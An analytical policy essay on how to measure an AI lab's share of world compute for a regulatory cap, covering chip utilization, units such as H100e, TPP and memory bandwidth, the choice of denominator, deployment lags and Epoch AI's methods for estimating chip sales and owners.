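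Dean assumed a utilization of 40% in his forecast, but a recent training run achieved much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of the 16-bit peak for steady running on Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations per second, while an H100 at Dean's 40% would do about 400 trillion. The B300's peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but in this comparison it does only 1.2 times as much training. The true gap between the chips is probably wider, because this compares one developer's result with an assumed figure. The comparison still shows how much the software and the model being trained can affect utilization.

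Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and large clusters stop when parts fail. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), splitting a model across eight chips instead of running it on one made a model with 8 billion parameters only 12% to 30% faster, and a model with 70 billion parameters 2.5 times as fast. Running a separate copy of the small model on each chip would have used the hardware better, but operators sometimes split a model anyway to get individual answers faster.

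Software can have as large an effect as a new chip. The same tests compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, that have identical rated speeds on Nvidia's B200. They performed equally on one chip, but on eight chips BF16 was 38% faster, probably because the software handled FP16 less efficiently. The B200 also outperformed the newer B300 by 24% to 27% on the larger model.

Using shorter numbers tends to speed up a chip by less than the doubling its rating implies. In *LLMQ* (2025), which trained models on consumer graphics cards, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers increased training speed by at most about 50%. When *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* served the 70-billion-parameter model on B200s, the 8-bit format was about a third faster than FP16 but no faster than BF16.

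Much of this matters less for a share than for a forecast of what a company can train. If every company reached 25% of its peak, the shares would be the same as if they all reached 100%. Errors come from differences in utilization between companies. Suppose Northwind, the invented company from earlier, has 10% of the world's H100e and reaches 40% utilization while everyone else reaches 20%. Northwind then does about 18% of the world's useful operations.

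Counting the operations a company actually performs seems like a poor basis for a cap. Only the company has the logs, and it could leave chips idle during the measurement period. A company could also exceed the cap by improving its software, without getting any more chips. People also calculate utilization differently. The Beam figure leaves out attention, which was about 2% of the model's arithmetic in that run, while the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* includes it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides work done in 4-bit numbers by the chip's 16-bit peak, so its percentages describe how fast training went, not how busy the chip was. Rated capacity at least measures what a cap is probably meant to limit, which is how much computing a company could do if it tried.

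### Units for training and for serving

Operations per second is a good measure for training, because a training run processes huge numbers of tokens at once and spends most of its time on multiplication. So H100e and TPP are both reasonable units for capping the ability to train models.

Serving is different, because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all of it about 48 times a second, so a single user can get at most 48 tokens a second. Each token needs about 140 billion operations (two per parameter), so the chip performs less than 7 trillion a second, or 0.3% of its rated speed. An H200, which has the same processor speed but faster memory, could produce up to 69 tokens a second.

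Operators improve on this by processing many users' requests together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but memory often remains the bottleneck. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) compared a B200 with an H200 on serving a language model in 8-bit numbers, and the B200 produced 1.58 times as many tokens per second. The B200 has 1.67 times the H200's memory bandwidth and more than twice its rated speed, so bandwidth predicts this result better. Bandwidth isn't always the better predictor, since the same paper also reports advantages for the B200 of 1.8 to 3.9 times in serving language models.

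Memory bandwidth is probably the better single unit for a cap on serving, at least when models write long answers. Reading a long prompt is more like training, because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together. Bandwidth has some value in training too. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* says that bandwidth helps developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

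A cap meant to cover both activities could apply its limit to two shares, one measured in H100e and the other in bandwidth. The US rule of January 2026 does something similar for single chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip bound for China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both requirements. However, the rule's 50% limit on total shipments is based on TPP alone.

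### Revising a legal unit

A unit that works today may not suit the chips of a few years from now. US export controls once rated computers by CTP, a measure in millions of theoretical operations per second. By 2006, officials had concluded that CTP couldn't adapt to changes in computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP gave similar ratings to machines built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialized supercomputers that mattered much more for national security. Officials replaced it with a new formula, adjusted peak performance.

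Measures for AI chips have had to change faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first criteria for these chips in October 2022, revised them a year later to use total processing performance (TPP) and chip area, and added memory bandwidth for exports to China in January 2026. Researchers have also changed their units. In 2024, Epoch AI was still calculating H100-equivalents from 16-bit rates.

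The next change could be to 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can process directly but Hopper chips can't. A GB200 performs 9 to 10 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second. If the H100e formula used 4-bit rates, with 8-bit rates for chips that lack a 4-bit mode, a GB200 would count as about five H100s instead of 2.5. Assuming that Trainium2 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8, the Nvidia owner's share in the example of the two fleets would rise from 56% to about two-thirds, even though neither fleet had changed.

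The effect on national comparisons is just as large. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. That estimate used 8-bit ratings for Blackwell chips. With 4-bit ratings, the figure was 49 times.

TPP would hardly change, because it multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits. A GB200 scores 36,000 to 40,000 at 4 bits, against 40,000 at 16 bits. This stability is useful in a law, but it comes from giving a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. If labs learn to train equally good models in 4-bit numbers, as some researchers are trying to do, TPP will understate how much more the newest chips can accomplish.

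Legislators could let a regulator define the unit, as the US does with export controls, and have it publish a table for converting every chip model into that unit. The table would need separate entries for variants of the same chip, because the 16-bit ratings in the Beam and *Format-Aware Fusion* papers for two versions of Blackwell differ by 11%. When the regulator changed the formula, it could calculate every company's share under both the old and new formulas for a year, so that a company over the cap only because of the change would have time to adjust.

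## Choosing the world total to divide by

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 9% of the AI compute sold since 2022, or 28% of the compute that five leading American labs were using. A regulator could defend either number as OpenAI's compute share. The denominator could include every AI chip sold, or only chips that are running, recent chip models, chips in large clusters, or chips that frontier labs use.

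| World total at the end of 2025 | Size (H100e) | OpenAI's share | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20M | 9% | Caps on ownership |
| Chips running, if deployment takes one quarter | 16M | 11% | Caps on use or control |
| Chips running, if deployment takes two quarters | 12M | 15% | Caps on use or control |
| Running chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation | 6.4M to 7.6M | 14% to 17% | Tracking who has the newest hardware |
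| Chips in clusters above a set size | No good estimate | Unknown | Limiting the largest training runs |
| Chips used by five US frontier labs | 6.1M | 28% | Comparing the labs with one another |

The choice of total affects OpenAI's share more than the uncertainty about its compute does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, a less than twofold range, while the highest share in the table is more than three times the lowest.

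The sold total works well for measuring ownership, because analysts can estimate both the owner's chips and the world total from sales. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* uses it to find that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It works less well for OpenAI, whose figure comes from the power capacity of the data centers it uses and so includes only running chips. The sold total of 20 million also includes chips still in crates.

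### Old chips, unsold chips and gaming chips

The 20 million covers data-center AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of startups such as Cerebras, which together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If they made up a full 10%, the total would be about 22 million and OpenAI's share would be 8%.

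Epoch AI doesn't subtract failed or scrapped chips from the total, although it puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. The resulting error is currently small because nearly all AI chips are young. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold by the end of 2022 made up about 3% of the total at the end of 2025, and those sold by the end of 2023 made up 9%. Even if every chip sold before 2024 were gone, OpenAI's share of the remainder would be under 10%.

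Many of the old chips also seem to be still working. The gentic.news article *AWS never retired an A100 server* reports that Amazon's cloud business still rents out all its servers with the A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. The outlet is minor, but the claim fits the current shortage of compute. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing. If chips lasted five years and sales stayed level for ten, the total sold would be twice the number still working, and every share calculated from that total would be half its true value.

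Under a cap, a company near its limit would also have reason to report its dead chips promptly, while thousands of small owners would have no reason to report theirs. The company's calculated share would then be lower than its true share. A regulator could avoid this by assuming the same lifespan for everyone's chips. Some companies would then have old chips that still worked but didn't count, although an A100 equals only about a third of an H100e.

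The 20 million excludes Nvidia's unsold stock. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owner data values this stock at $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Taken at face value, that would be roughly 800,000 H100e, or 4% of the sold total, although inventory can include unfinished parts. Leaving it out is reasonable because no one can run a model on it. But a company that expected to exceed a cap could ask its supplier to hold finished chips until after the measuring date, so a regulator might want to count chips held for a particular buyer.

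Gaming GPUs are the most numerous chips excluded from the total. They are spread over millions of homes, and no company could gather them for a large training run, so they are a poor measure of how much compute anyone could compete with. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue has come from data-center products in recent years, and gaming cards are only part of the rest. But gaming cards tend to cost much less per rated operation than data-center chips, so their share of the world's operations per second could be well above their share of revenue. A lab near a cap would have an incentive to include them, because a larger total would lower its share.

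Scientific supercomputers hardly affect the total. Epoch AI's count includes about 44,500 MI300A chips that AMD supplied for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. If each were worth a full H100e, they would make up 0.2% of the total. National laboratories also use such machines for AI research, so there isn't a strong reason to exclude them.

### China's chips

Chinese companies had acquired about 1.15 million H100e through official sales by the end of 2025, or nearly 6% of the total sold. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 710,000 from Huawei, 400,000 from Nvidia and 35,000 from Cambricon. AMD's sales to China were small.

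Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share but not the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. Nvidia recorded a sale for each of those chips, usually to a server maker or a smaller cloud company in Asia, so the 20 million total presumably already includes them under another owner. Attributing them to China raises its share to about 9%. The total also already includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, counted under the cloud companies that own them.

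China's share also depends heavily on the unit. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls that has low processing speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that these count as only 224,000 H100e, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's official holdings would be about 11% of the total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also gets 11% by measuring Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts.

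These disputes matter much more for a cap on China than for a cap on OpenAI. Using the US government's estimate that Huawei made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what Epoch AI assumes, would lower China's official share from almost 6% to about 4% but raise OpenAI's by less than 0.2 percentage points. If a US regulator excluded all Chinese holdings, including the smuggled chips, because it couldn't inspect them, OpenAI's share would rise from 8.7% to 9.6%. So a cap on American labs doesn't need a precise count of China's chips, but including a rough estimate is better than leaving them out, since the cap is meant to limit a share of the world's compute.

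### From sale to first use

To work out how many of the chips sold are running, analysts have to estimate the deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which is often a server maker rather than the company that will run the chips. The server maker builds the chips into machines and ships them. The data-center operator then has to install and connect the machines, and sometimes wait for a building or electricity.

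Most of the public evidence on how long this takes comes from one cloud company, CoreWeave. In May 2025, it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips "within weeks" of getting access to the data centers. Unlike the first figure, the second leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for the building, and neither includes time at the server maker. CoreWeave probably installs AI chips faster than many other buyers, because it earns nearly all its money from renting them out.

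Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's lag fell from a quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year, partly because a longer lag would have left CoreWeave with billions of dollars of idle chips in storage. Even so, it estimates that about 8% of CoreWeave's compute was waiting for power at the end of 2025. For the world as a whole, a one-quarter lag would mean that 20% of the compute sold wasn't running yet, and a two-quarter lag would mean 40%.

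The lag can also change suddenly. In early 2025, overheating problems kept many cloud companies from putting new racks of Nvidia's GB200 into service for months, so the gap between sold and running compute was unusually wide in the first half of that year. Epoch AI argues that such a problem would eventually reduce chip sales if it lasted, because customers wouldn't keep paying for hardware they couldn't install, so strong sales suggest in hindsight that there was no severe bottleneck. A regulator who has to calculate a share this quarter doesn't have the benefit of that hindsight.

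Using the same lag for every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a full year and the rest start running immediately. Suppose the total sold grows from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e during the year. All the older chips and a third of the 13.3 million new ones are running, which makes 11.1 million. An analyst who applied the typical one-year lag to every chip would count only 6.7 million.

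The sales data don't count chips at the same stage for every company. Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, which could mean they had arrived or were running. If they were running, adjusting for the lag before chips come into use would wrongly exclude some of them.

A longer lag would also lower the estimate of OpenAI's compute, so the 15% in the table is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips from its electricity use by assuming that OpenAI buys a mix of chips similar to the mix Nvidia sells. With a longer lag, fewer of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have been Blackwells, which provide more computing power per megawatt than the older Hoppers. Epoch AI says uncertainty about the lag could lower its estimate of OpenAI's computing power per megawatt by about 17%. That would leave OpenAI with roughly 1.4 million H100e, or 12% of the 12 million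 running. OpenAI's share of running compute therefore seems to depend less on the lag than the table suggests.

If a regulator divided a company's running chips by all chips sold, the company could lower its measured share by leaving chips switched off. Suppose the invented company Northwind owned 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Leaving half of them in crates would cut its share from 20% to 10%, and it could switch them on after the inspection. Counting only running chips in both totals would still let Northwind lower its share this way. A better rule might count every chip from a fixed time after delivery, say 90 days, whether or not it was running. The regulator would then need delivery dates but wouldn't have to estimate the lag before chips start running.

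### Matching the dates

The sold total roughly tripled in 2025. If a stock triples in a year at a steady rate, it grows each quarter by a factor of

3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32

Dividing a lab's compute today by a world total from three months ago therefore overstates its share by about 32%. A lab with a true share of 8% would appear to have 10.5% and to exceed a 10% cap. A one-month-old total would overstate the share by 10%, and a six-month-old total by 73%.

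The error depends on the growth rate. If compute grew 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projected, a three-month gap would cause a 22% error. In the last quarter of 2025, the total actually rose 25%, from about 16 million to 20 million H100e sold. Old data on the lab has the opposite effect. If a lab grew as fast as the world but its figure were three months older than the total, its share would appear about 24% too low.

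Published figures make this mistake easy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of "more than 15 million" H100s. Dividing OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 by that number yields nearly 12% instead of 9%.

The total combines figures from different dates. Nvidia's financial year ends in January. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs from Broadcom's quarterly figures, and Broadcom's quarters end about two months before the calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts both companies' figures to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were steady within each reporting period, which is slightly wrong when sales are rising. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is from February 5, 2026, five weeks after the end of 2025.

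Revisions can also change the total for a past date. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a January update raised the estimated compute of Google's TPUs by 36%, which would add about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. In March, after Amazon published its own figure, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, removing about 700,000 H100e. The two corrections largely cancel out, but either one alone would have changed every lab's share by around 4% or 5% of its value.

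Companies shouldn't choose their own reporting dates. Data centers often open in large steps, as when SpaceX's Colossus 2 started up with 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. A company would prefer to count its own compute the day before such an opening and divide by the latest possible world total, because both choices make its share look smaller. A rule that set one date for both numbers would prevent this, although the regulator would still have to wait months for the chipmakers' accounts.

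### What "frontier" could mean

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the US share of "global frontier AI compute" at about 75% and China's at 15%. It doesn't define "frontier", which could exclude old chips, small clusters or companies that don't build leading models. Each exclusion would produce a different total.

Limiting the total to recent chips would show who has the hardware that trains new models most efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said 3 million. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 6.4 to 7.6 million H100e, most of which could have been running by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes a chip mix for OpenAI in which Blackwells provide 63% of the compute, or 1.1 million H100e. That would give OpenAI 14% to 17% of running Blackwell compute, which is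 higher than its share of all running chips.

Other companies' chips don't fit neatly into Nvidia's generations. Amazon launched Trainium2 in late 2024, around the same time as Blackwell, but Trainium2 is much slower. Although a rule based on launch dates would include it, a rule based on speed could exclude it, along with nearly half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Older chips can also still train large models, so a company could stay under a cap on recent chips by buying more of last year's. The regulator would also have to update which chips count as recent with every new generation.

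A total limited to large clusters would fit a cap aimed at the biggest training runs, because those runs need many chips that can exchange data quickly. But no complete list of large clusters exists, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its database of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. Five of the best-documented campuses (Colossus 1 and 2, Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas) together had about 1.5 million H100e in late 2025, less than a tenth of the world's running compute. If these five were the whole list, SpaceX's share would be 38%, whereas its lab used about 4% of all running compute.

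Someone would also have to decide what counts as one cluster. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both in the Memphis area, each had just under 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If the total included only clusters above 300,000 H100e, they would be counted only if they were treated as a single cluster. Amazon's Project Rainier, which supplies Anthropic, is spread over several data centers, including sites in Indiana and Mississippi. Developers would soon learn to build sites just below the threshold and register them separately.

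A total limited to frontier labs has similar problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and its central estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100e. It leaves out the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon and every Chinese lab. OpenAI would have a reason to argue for a longer list, because adding labs with another 2 million H100e would lower its share from 28% to 21%. The other four labs would make the same argument.

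Epoch AI also admits that it has no general definition of "frontier" use. It is unsure, for example, how much of Google DeepMind's work supports ordinary Google products, or whether to treat image and video models as frontier AI. The definition matters because a lab's share depends partly on how other companies use their chips. If Meta moved 500,000 H100e from its recommender systems to its AI lab, OpenAI's share of the labs' total would fall from 28% to 26%, even though OpenAI and the world would each have as many chips as before.

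"Frontier" therefore seems more useful for deciding which companies a cap covers than which chips go into the denominator. Lawmakers could limit the cap to developers of leading models and still divide by all running data-center AI chips. A mistake about whether the cap covers a lab would then affect that lab but wouldn't change everyone else's share.

### Caps that nearly everyone would break

The choice of total affects how many labs would exceed a 10% cap. If the total is 16 million running H100e, only OpenAI would exceed it on Epoch AI's central estimates, with Google DeepMind just below at 9.9%. If the total is the five labs' own compute, all five would exceed it, with shares of 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would be over the cap by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

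The labs couldn't fix this by redistributing chips among themselves. Their five shares add up to 100% and so average 20%, which means at least one lab must exceed any cap below 20%. All the labs could comply with a 15% cap only if the total included at least seven of them.

Cutting back wouldn't help much either. If OpenAI gave up half of its compute, the labs' total would also shrink, from 6.1 million to about 5.3 million H100e. OpenAI would still have 17% of it, and Google DeepMind's share would rise from 26% to 30% without adding any chips. A regulator that wanted to restrict every lab could make a very strict rule look mild by using a narrow total like this one. A lab that wanted no real limit would ask for the broadest total, including gaming GPUs and unsold inventory.

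Lawmakers could try to correct for a narrow total by choosing a higher percentage. A cap of 26% of the five labs' compute would have allowed each lab about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, the same as a cap of 10% of the running total. But the two caps would soon diverge if the labs grew faster than the rest of the industry, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. If all five labs quadrupled their compute every year while the world's running compute tripled, OpenAI's share of running compute would double from 11% to 22% in two and a half years, but its share of the five labs' compute would still be 28%.

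## Estimating the world's chips and their owners from company accounts

Chipmakers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates chip sales from revenue and then estimates how many of the chips each company owns. Using this method, it puts total sales at 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

Most of the inputs are guesses within a range. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, picking values at random from these ranges each time, and reports the median with a 90% interval. Some of its figures have no interval, but only because it has no probabilistic model for them.

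### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. For each chip model and each quarter, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × that model's share of it ÷ average price

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI assumes that 1% to 5% of compute revenue comes from software and cloud services and excludes that share. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip model, but its executives describe them on earnings calls. They said, for example, that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

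H100s and H200s, the Hopper chips sold outside China, accounted for about 80% of Nvidia's compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. That share would be about $82 billion for the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024. Dividing the revenue by $28,200, near the middle of that range, gives 2.9 million chips. The lowest price gives 3.3 million and the highest gives 2.6 million. Epoch AI's full model, which calculates quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

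Chip prices are hard to determine. The last of Nvidia's flagship AI products with an official list price may have been a server from 2020, so Epoch AI relies on journalists and analysts, whose figures for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of these figures are for the chip alone, and others are for its share of a complete server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips. Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, but other companies assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

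Blackwell prices are also uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while HSBC analysts put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GB200, after allowing for the networking equipment in the rack. It adds 10% to 20% for the newer GB300, which has more memory.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

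In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for the chips the company had shipped outside China through October. He said it had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the actual number of chips was 3 million.

| Chips sold outside China to October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
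|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3M | 4M | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54M | 3M | −15% |
| Both, counted as chips | 6.84M | 7M | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7M | 11.5M | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips but not in H100e, because each missing Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Since the model has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. This could explain about half of the gap of 460,000 Blackwells. The 300,000 extra Hoppers represent $8 billion or $9 billion in revenue, which would buy a little over 200,000 Blackwells at the model's prices. Epoch AI is wary of this explanation because Nvidia's comments on the split between the generations were fairly specific.

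The assumed Blackwell prices could also be too high. The model's Blackwell revenue is roughly $100 billion, so 3 million chips would mean an average price of about $33,000, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. The average could be that low if many customers bought cheaper versions, such as the B100 or B200s outside the GB200 racks. Those versions are also somewhat slower, so the model would undercount computing power by less than it undercounts chips. Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, well short of 6 million.

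The dollar figures for Hoppers differ more than the chip counts do. The model's estimate of Hopper sales is about $126 billion, compared with Huang's $100 billion. Huang was probably rounding. The model's figure also includes sales of the L40, a lesser data-center chip that Epoch AI doesn't track separately, but one analyst expected those to reach only $2 billion or $3 billion in 2023.

The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's numbers when it set its Hopper prices. According to its changelog, Epoch AI (2026) found in January that a bug had made the prices in its model higher than intended. With the bug fixed, the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia seemed to have sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. It was sensible to use the best evidence available, but the model can't then be tested against the numbers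 it was adjusted to fit. The 15% miss on Blackwells is probably a better guide to the error in periods for which Nvidia gives no count. The newest chips also matter most for the total. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) had data-center revenue of $51.2 billion, more than in the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2024.

Another check compares the modeled chips with the supply of parts. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD took up 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 (99% in the first quarter) and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If the true number of chips had been much larger, TSMC couldn't have packaged them all. The check makes a large overcount less likely to go unnoticed, but it would not reveal a moderate undercount, because analysts' estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity differ by about 15%.

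Nvidia's unsold stock, which the total leaves out, could contain considerably more compute than its dollar value suggests, because Nvidia's accounts value stock at the cost of making it. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs only $3,480 to make. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which alone would be 3.5% of the world total.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese chipmakers

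Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, but it buys them through Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives said that custom processors made up about 65% of that revenue, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that Google paid around $12 billion of the $13 billion. For 2024, Epoch AI could directly subtract the $987 million that Meta spent with Broadcom, which Meta had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

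Epoch AI then estimates the price of a TPU from what it costs to make:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at 50% to 65%. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Google would pay about $12,500. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, close to most other estimates, although one research firm gives $8,000.

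The mix of TPU versions is a bigger problem. A billion dollars buys about 83,000 TPUv7s or 240,000 of the simpler TPUv6e, and neither company publishes the split. Epoch AI relied heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. When Epoch revised the assumed mix and margins in January 2026, its estimate of the TPUs' total compute rose by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5% and of Google's spending by 3%. The accounts therefore establish Google's spending fairly well, but leave much more uncertainty about how much compute it got. The current estimate is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

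For Amazon, Epoch AI now uses the company's own count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch's earlier estimate was 1.8 times as high and was based on two large data-center sites and guesses about their share of the total. A later version of the same calculation gives 1.9 million, and its interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million barely includes Amazon's figure. An outside estimate can evidently be wrong by nearly a factor of two when a company makes chips for itself and discloses nothing about them.

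AMD reports a single data-center revenue figure that covers both AI chips and ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in revenue in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI could only guess that they made up 25% to 40% of data-center revenue. AMD sells so much less than Nvidia that this uncertainty has little effect on the estimated world total.

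For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates instead of using company accounts. It assumes about 800,000 chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval seems too narrow. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 700,000 chips and a larger proportion of the slower model. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to at most about 160,000 H100e, far below the interval. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would explain the difference, but hasn't confirmed this.

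Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese chipmaker, is the easiest case because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold in 2025, which was 117,436. Some were cheap chips for small devices, and Epoch AI estimated from their revenue that there were about 7,200 of them. That leaves about 110,000 AI chips, a count that doesn't rely on a guess about their price. A cap could require every chipmaker to report unit sales by model, which would remove the largest source of error in the rest of the method.

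### Dividing Nvidia's sales among owners

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners, because through 2025 Google owned all of its TPUs and Amazon owned all of its Trainiums. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide among owners, because it has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. In the quarter to October 2026, three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), but any of the three could be buying for several data-center companies.

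Nvidia also uses purchase orders, product specifications and other information to estimate how much of its revenue comes from the final buyers. In most quarters of 2025, it attributed about half of its data-center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to its top five customers, which include Meta. The later share is similar but covers one more large buyer, so the hyperscalers' part of Nvidia's sales had fallen.

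To split that half among companies, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Alphabet 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. In both sets of estimates, Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta.

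For example, the analysts' figures for Meta average about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers brought in 88% of that revenue. Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought only data-center products from Nvidia, so Meta's share of data-center revenue was 9.5% ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

Those figures are from 2024, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's capital spending in 2025. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI found this unlikely and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026 was $194 billion, and 13% of that is $25 billion, about a third of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending in 2025.

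The adjustment is plausible, but other evidence doesn't settle whether it is right. Epoch AI also estimated Meta's purchases directly from the company's capital spending and again got 11%. But Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been 12.5% of those sold. It never confirmed whether it bought that many.

The last step turns the share of revenue into chips. Hyperscalers probably pay 5% to 10% less than other buyers and so get more chips for the same money. If *d* is their discount and *h* their share of the market, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

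(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, this gives 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. According to the model, Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Meta's 13% share would be 330,000 Blackwells, or about 345,000 after the adjustment, which is roughly 860,000 H100e. At 11%, it would be about 730,000 H100e. Hoppers, later purchases and AMD chips bring Meta to its total of 2.3 million. The AMD part is especially uncertain, because Epoch AI puts Meta's share of the relevant AMD chips in 2025 at 30% to 60%.

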